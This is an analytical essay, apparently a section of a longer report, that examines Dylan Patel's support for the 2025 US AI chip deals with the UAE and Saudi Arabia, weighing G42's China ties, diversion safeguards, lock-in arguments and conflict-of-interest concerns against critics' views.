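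Later events fit his June view better. Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in an interview that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had ignored more than a year of warnings about companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China (Faisal, 2026, *Top Republican Senator Says Lutnick Ignored His Warnings on AI Chips*). One was Megaspeed, a Singapore datacenter operator that Cotton had asked the Commerce Department to investigate in October 2025. By November 2026, senior lawmakers from both parties were pressing for tighter controls (IANS, 2026, *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs*).

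### G42's ties to China

G42 did work with both sides until late 2023. Mike Gallagher, then the Republican chair of the House select committee on China, told the Commerce Department that G42 had "active relationships with blacklisted entities", including Huawei and the Beijing Genomics Institute. G42 replied that such partnerships were standard practice among global technology companies, according to Space War. Il Foglio reports that G42 built its datacenters with Huawei equipment and that its investment arm held about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company.

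In December 2023 G42 said it would switch to American hardware. "We cannot work with both sides," its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times, as Fortune (2023) reports. G42 then began removing its Chinese equipment and selling its Chinese investments.

The CIA played a part in this change. The Jerusalem Post, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says the agency sent a veteran officer to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to find out whether G42 could be trusted. The officer told Emirati officials what changes Washington expected, and the operation eased American suspicions. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under a binding security agreement, which the companies developed in consultation with both governments.

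A former senior US official was not persuaded, telling Middle East Eye shortly after the November 2025 approvals, "I don't think the UAE is going to be loyal to the US." *American National Security FOR SALE*, by the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic staff, cites press reports suggesting that G42 had tried to obscure its Chinese ties by moving its holdings to a new investment firm.

### The missile allegation

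The most serious allegation against G42 is that it gave Huawei technology that China then used to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that US intelligence agencies had learned of the transfer in 2022.

Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* reports that, according to the newspaper, the technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight. It was unclear whether G42 knew that the Chinese military would use the technology, and the UAE may not have broken any law. G42 rejected the claims as "false and defamatory allegations" from sources "with questionable motive and intent", according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025).

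*New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a brief from the Washington research institute FDD, described G42's involvement as "unconfirmed", even though FDD wanted the government to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE.

Senate Democrats go further in their document, which IANS's *US Senate Democrats allege UAE investments influenced Trump policy* dates to June 2026. They wrote that US intelligence officials had "reportedly caught the firm providing U.S. technology" that improved Chinese missiles. Their only source for this is the Financial Times report. Middle East Eye, The Week and FDD summarise that report, and none of them describes the technology as American. The Democrats cite no finding by a court or by BIS, so this remains an allegation. If the transfer happened, it came before G42's break with Chinese suppliers.

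The document is mainly about corruption. It alleges that officials and entities linked to the UAE invested half a billion dollars in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, and that the administration then made at least ten decisions in the country's favour. It says this raises the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. Trump has denied knowing about the investment. If the allegation is true, it supports Schneider's fear that political interests would interfere with enforcement.

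Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, has been more cautious about G42 itself. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Van Hollen, Kim, and Slotkin Push for Vote on Senate Floor* (2026), she said in February 2026 that American officials thought G42 "could be a conduit" for technology going to China. In the same speech she accused the UAE of "a long history of helping China acquire sensitive chips", but gave no examples. Her July statement referred to "reported concerns" about diversion.

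### G42's safeguards and the evidence of diversion

G42's security measures, as Semafor describes them, cover much of what Patel and colleagues asked for. The company encrypts its computers and keeps them physically separate from cameras, cooling and other equipment that attackers might use to get in. It screens customers, workers and visitors, and does not let Chinese nationals work at the sites. It also monitors computing activity for signs that a customer is training a model large enough to raise national security concerns, which counting racks would not reveal.

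These measures helped G42 get export licences under the Biden administration. But they depend largely on G42 policing itself, so it matters that G42 later agreed to let American officials check its UAE clusters.

The US government's requirements are less clear. The Commerce Department announced its November 2025 conditions without details, and the July 2026 rule itself attaches no security conditions to G42's exemption for AI chips. BIS also said it intended to look favourably on applications to export chips and servers involving MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, disputes the criticism and says the rule will strengthen AI security.

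There appears to be no documented case of diversion from the Gulf deals. The missile allegation concerns an earlier transfer of different technology, and Megaspeed is in Singapore. The Senate Democrats listed no Gulf case in their document, though they had strong reason to include one. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that the safeguards work, because the deals are recent. G42 received its first approval under them in November 2025, and Stargate UAE had still not opened in late October 2026. Remote access would also be harder to discover than smuggling, because no chips would be missing.

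## Where does Patel's view fall in the debate over exporting chips to the Gulf?

Patel supported the deals, as the White House did, but he shared several of the critics' worries about security. He had already favored looser exports, having objected to the Diffusion Rule four months before the Trump administration dropped it.

### Patel on the Diffusion Rule

In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, published two days after the Biden administration issued the rule, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) called it "effectively regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google". They meant that the rule would protect the largest American cloud companies from competition, because those companies would easily get permission to build abroad while smaller rivals ran into the national caps. One cluster of 13,000 GB300s, costing about $1 billion, could use up a country's entire basic allowance.

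They thought the rule's controls were justified if AI would soon decide whether the United States remained the dominant power, but shortsighted and harmful to American companies if AI took longer to matter. They also described serious loopholes in the older controls. Traders were re-exporting Nvidia chips to China, and ByteDance was renting chips from cloud providers abroad. Malaysia was their main example of a country with suspiciously large datacenter plans, but they saw "a similar story" in the Middle East.

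Patel and colleagues thought the rule was looser for Gulf buyers than what came before. Each company there could buy up to 1,699 H100-equivalents a year without a licence. They expected G42 to be "unaffected", since it could keep expanding in the United States and get licences elsewhere.

Patel discussed the rule again in a podcast interview published on 21 January 2025, Unsupervised Learning's *SemiAnalysis Founder Dylan Patel on New AI Regulations*. According to an automated summary on the site TubeGraph, he said the rule badly hurt cloud companies that served national AI projects in the Middle East and elsewhere, and showed those countries that Washington could cut them off at any point. He suggested that Trump might care less about human rights than Biden had, and might use access to chips to gain economic influence or sell American energy and weapons. This was a good guess, since the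 Gulf deals came with large pledges to invest in the United States.

The May article continued much of what Patel and his colleagues had argued in January. They already disliked the caps then and thought that giant foreign campuses could relieve the American power shortage. They had also predicted that Gulf governments would be especially effective at lobbying the White House.

Their tone on security did change. In January they expected the US government to be "caught flat footed" by shell companies buying chips in small lots. That is closer to Patel's June complaints about enforcement than to the May article's reassurances.

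### How the White House used Patel's support

On X, Patel called the deals "complete wins" and added, "Now we must execute on security." David Sacks quoted Patel in their defence.

Patel was a useful ally for Sacks because he ran a research firm known for its detailed chip data and had no part in negotiating the deals. On security, though, the two were partly relying on each other, since the May article had cited Sacks's remark about counting racks. Sacks's use of Patel therefore shows that Patel had influence, but adds no evidence that the security plans were adequate.

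The post was also more enthusiastic than the May article or the June talk. Calling the deals "complete wins" made sense only if the government did the security work that Patel said still needed to be done.

### Would the deals tie the Gulf to American technology?

Patel and colleagues argued in May that the deals would lock in the Middle East as a customer of American technology at China's expense. Huawei could not make enough of its Ascend AI chips to sell them outside China, so the Gulf would adopt American hardware before China could win any of the market. The same week, the Commerce Department also gave Gulf buyers a legal reason to avoid Huawei, warning companies that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls.

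Critics drew the opposite conclusion from Huawei's shortage. They argued that if China had no chips to sell, it could not have offered the Gulf a rival deal, so the United States could have held out for better terms.

The firm's January article supports the critics. In it, Patel and colleagues rejected as "incorrect" the argument that Huawei and China could use the Diffusion Rule to gain influence abroad. If strict caps would not have helped Huawei, the United States did not need to offer the UAE 500,000 chips a year to keep Huawei out. The two articles are consistent only if the aim was to win Gulf customers before Huawei became a threat.

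Patel expected China to catch up in compute, and said in the June talk that it was "kind of wrong" to think otherwise. Huawei had connected 384 of its chips into a single system, after Nvidia had tried and failed to bring a similar 256-chip design into production. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had enough tools to make millions of AI chips.

By 2026 Patel expected this to take longer. In the podcast interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, he put China's share of new AI computing capacity below 10%. He said China still relied mostly on smuggled chips, chips TSMC had unknowingly made for Huawei, and imported memory. He expected Chinese output to rise sharply in 2028 and thought China could add 50 GW in 2029, though that capacity would do only as much work as 20 GW of American chips.

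On that timetable, China will have few chips to export before 2028, and its own companies will probably want most of them. The United States could therefore have bargained longer in 2025 without losing the Gulf to Huawei. The deals give American suppliers about three years to establish themselves, but this matters only if customers then find it hard to switch.

Mowshowitz doubted that buying chips locks a customer in. Datacenter owners replace their chips every few years and can switch suppliers when they do. Switching is expensive, because engineers have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips, but a state-backed company could afford it. Hancock describes the Gulf's bet on Nvidia as so large that turmoil at the company threatened the region's AI plans in November 2026. That shows how dependent the Gulf now is on Nvidia, but it also gives Gulf buyers a reason to look for other suppliers.

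Owning American chips does not tie anyone to American AI models. In the 2026 interview, Patel said someone could easily buy a rack of GB300s, download the weights of Kimi, a Chinese model, and sell access to it at a profit. A Gulf company could do the same. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) argues that chip sales may do little to counter cheap, open Chinese models. It adds that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have spent nearly a decade building datacenters and telecom networks in the region, and that much of this equipment is still running.

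The argument for lock-in is more convincing where American companies operate the chips. In January, Patel and colleagues explained that the Diffusion Rule still let Chinese companies rent from American clouds because the more they depended on those clouds, the easier it would be to cut them off. A Gulf ministry that rents from Microsoft could be cut off in the same way. Washington has less leverage over chips that G42 owns, because it can refuse to license new ones but cannot easily take back those already delivered. Older chips also keep their value when supply is short. In his earlier 2026 interview, Patel said that an H100 was worth more than it had been three years before, because newer models could do more with it.

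The Iran war has made the bargain less attractive to Gulf governments. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* reports that their advisers now ask whether siding with the United States bought them security or made them targets. Iran's attacks were less fierce on Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait, which had hedged more between the powers. Amazon's datacenters were also processing targeting data for the US military while they hosted Gulf banks and public services. Gulf rulers may respond by keeping the option of working with China, whichever chips they own.

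### Compute and leverage for authoritarian states

Some opponents would object to the deals even if no chip helped China, because they do not want the United States to give authoritarian monarchies more computing power or more influence over American companies. Patel mentioned this objection in June, saying it was "a little bit odd" to give power to kingdoms run by princes, but he did not answer it.

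One year's allocation of its own chips might be enough for G42 to attempt a training run as large as the main one for Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models. G42's reported share of 100,000 chips a year would draw about 200–310 MW, and Patel said in 2026 that the Mythos run had used less than 200 MW for about two months. Matching Anthropic would be much harder, because AI labs, by Patel's estimate, use about half of their compute for research and only a tenth to develop the finished model.

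The Diffusion Rule would have limited this because, as Patel and colleagues explained, it allowed companies to train the most advanced closed models only in the United States and 18 close allies. The Trump administration dropped the rule. In May, Patel and colleagues wanted checks on who rented the chips but did not ask for a new limit on where models could be trained. Those checks would not stop G42 from using its own chips.

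The other worry is that a Gulf ruler could threaten to shut down or seize American companies' datacenters. According to CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*, the United States gains influence by spreading its technology but comes to depend on infrastructure abroad. This dependence looks small in Patel's newer forecasts, which imply more than 200 GW of AI compute worldwide by the end of 2028. The full 5 GW campus would be about 2.5% of that. Losing access to Abu Dhabi would hurt OpenAI much more than the industry as a whole.

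Hostile neighbours can also threaten the datacenters. Marks notes in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions* that Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, had warned before the war that drones made the UAE and Saudi Arabia dangerous places for critical AI datacenters. Iran has since struck Amazon's sites, confirming the danger.

In ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal*, Mowshowitz wrote that he did not trust the Gulf states, but that the United States might find an arrangement in which it did not have to. They could host many datacenters, earn a return on their investment and have compute for local use, without really controlling the chips. The plan for the four-fifths of the UAE's chips meant for American companies resembles this arrangement, but the plan for the remaining fifth does not, because G42 could use those chips, in Patel's words, "to do whatever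 they want".

### The Trump family's business with MGX

Critics also suspected that private business had influenced the deals. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs both G42 and MGX. About two weeks before Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, World Liberty Financial, announced that MGX would pay for a $2 billion stake in the exchange Binance with World Liberty's digital dollar. World Liberty could earn interest on the money backing those coins. The Binance transaction was separate from the half-billion-dollar investment in World Liberty that Senate Democrats later highlighted.

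The White House replied that there was no conflict of interest because Trump's assets were in a trust managed by his children. This is a weak answer, because Trump's family could still profit and he could still know where the money came from. But a conflict of interest is far from proof that the UAE bought the chip deal, which even the Senate Democrats called only a possibility.

Patel did not mention MGX's payment in the June talk. His arguments about money and electricity would be just as strong or weak if the motives were corrupt. But the payment makes it harder to trust the administration to "execute on security", because officials might have to punish a company whose chairman does business with the president's family.

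### Where Patel agreed with each side

The administration and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted to spread American AI technology abroad. Their best argument was that Gulf states would build AI anyway, so it was better that they use American products. *Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Others Strike Deals with Saudi Arabia’s Humain* reported that supporters worried refusing to sell would push buyers towards Chinese chipmakers and weaken their ties with Washington. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) went further, describing the first approvals as a repeatable model for the rest of the Gulf, East Africa and South Asia. It also recommended that Washington set a clear delivery timetable, since chips lose their lead quickly.

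Analysts writing for the Carnegie Endowment and the national security site Lawfare took a middle position. They thought the deals could be acceptable if Washington limited them, enforced security and won concessions in return. Patel also wanted enforced security, but he was much more enthusiastic about the size of the deals.

| Question | White House | Patel | Mowshowitz and Schneider |
|---|---|---|---|
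| Is diversion a serious risk? | Sacks thought it easy to prevent | Smuggling unlikely; renting needs strict checks | Mowshowitz thought renting the likelier problem |
| Can Washington enforce the terms? | Yes | Prepared to in May 2025; unable to in June | Schneider put the chance at 15% |
| Do chip sales tie the Gulf to the United States? | Yes | Yes, if Washington enforces security | Mowshowitz doubted it |
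| Are the deals good? | Yes | Yes | Not on the announced terms |

In the June talk, Patel described the debate more crudely, as one between "EAs" and "capitalists". EAs are effective altruists, whose movement has funded much of the work on the dangers of advanced AI. In his telling, they asked why America was sending its GPUs to the Middle East, while capitalists were delighted by the GPUs and the money. He said he was on one side without saying which, but he clearly meant the capitalists, since he went on to call the deals good.

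The joke leaves out many of the deals' opponents. Warren and Schneider objected mainly over national security and corruption, which have little to do with effective altruism. It also hides how much Patel conceded to critics about Gulf loyalties, renting and enforcement. He disagreed with them mainly about the benefits.

### Patel's views in 2026

Patel does not seem to have withdrawn his support, but the Gulf was less prominent in his 2026 interviews. He listed Australia, Malaysia, Indonesia and India as countries outside the United States where companies were building datacenters much faster.

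By the later 2026 interview, Dylan Patel was more positive about export controls than he had been in the June 2025 talk. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that the controls had been a notable success, since China was so far behind on compute. Dylan Patel agreed that they explained part of the gap, but said that American investors' greater willingness to fund risky start-ups had also contributed. His answer gives some support to people who wanted tighter limits on the Gulf, because it means that controls can work despite poor enforcement.

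He also grew more worried about who would control the new compute. In 2025 he had presented extra chips for OpenAI as a benefit of the Gulf deals. By 2026 he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to control most of the world's usable compute within a few years, and called this concentration "scary as hell". He said he didn't trust the two companies' chief executives or the government.

Patel's forecasts still implied that the AI industry would welcome Gulf money. SemiAnalysis projected about $11 trillion of AI investment from 2024 to 2029, of which companies would have to borrow about $5 trillion, and Patel thought a shortage of capital would slow the expansion of chip production.
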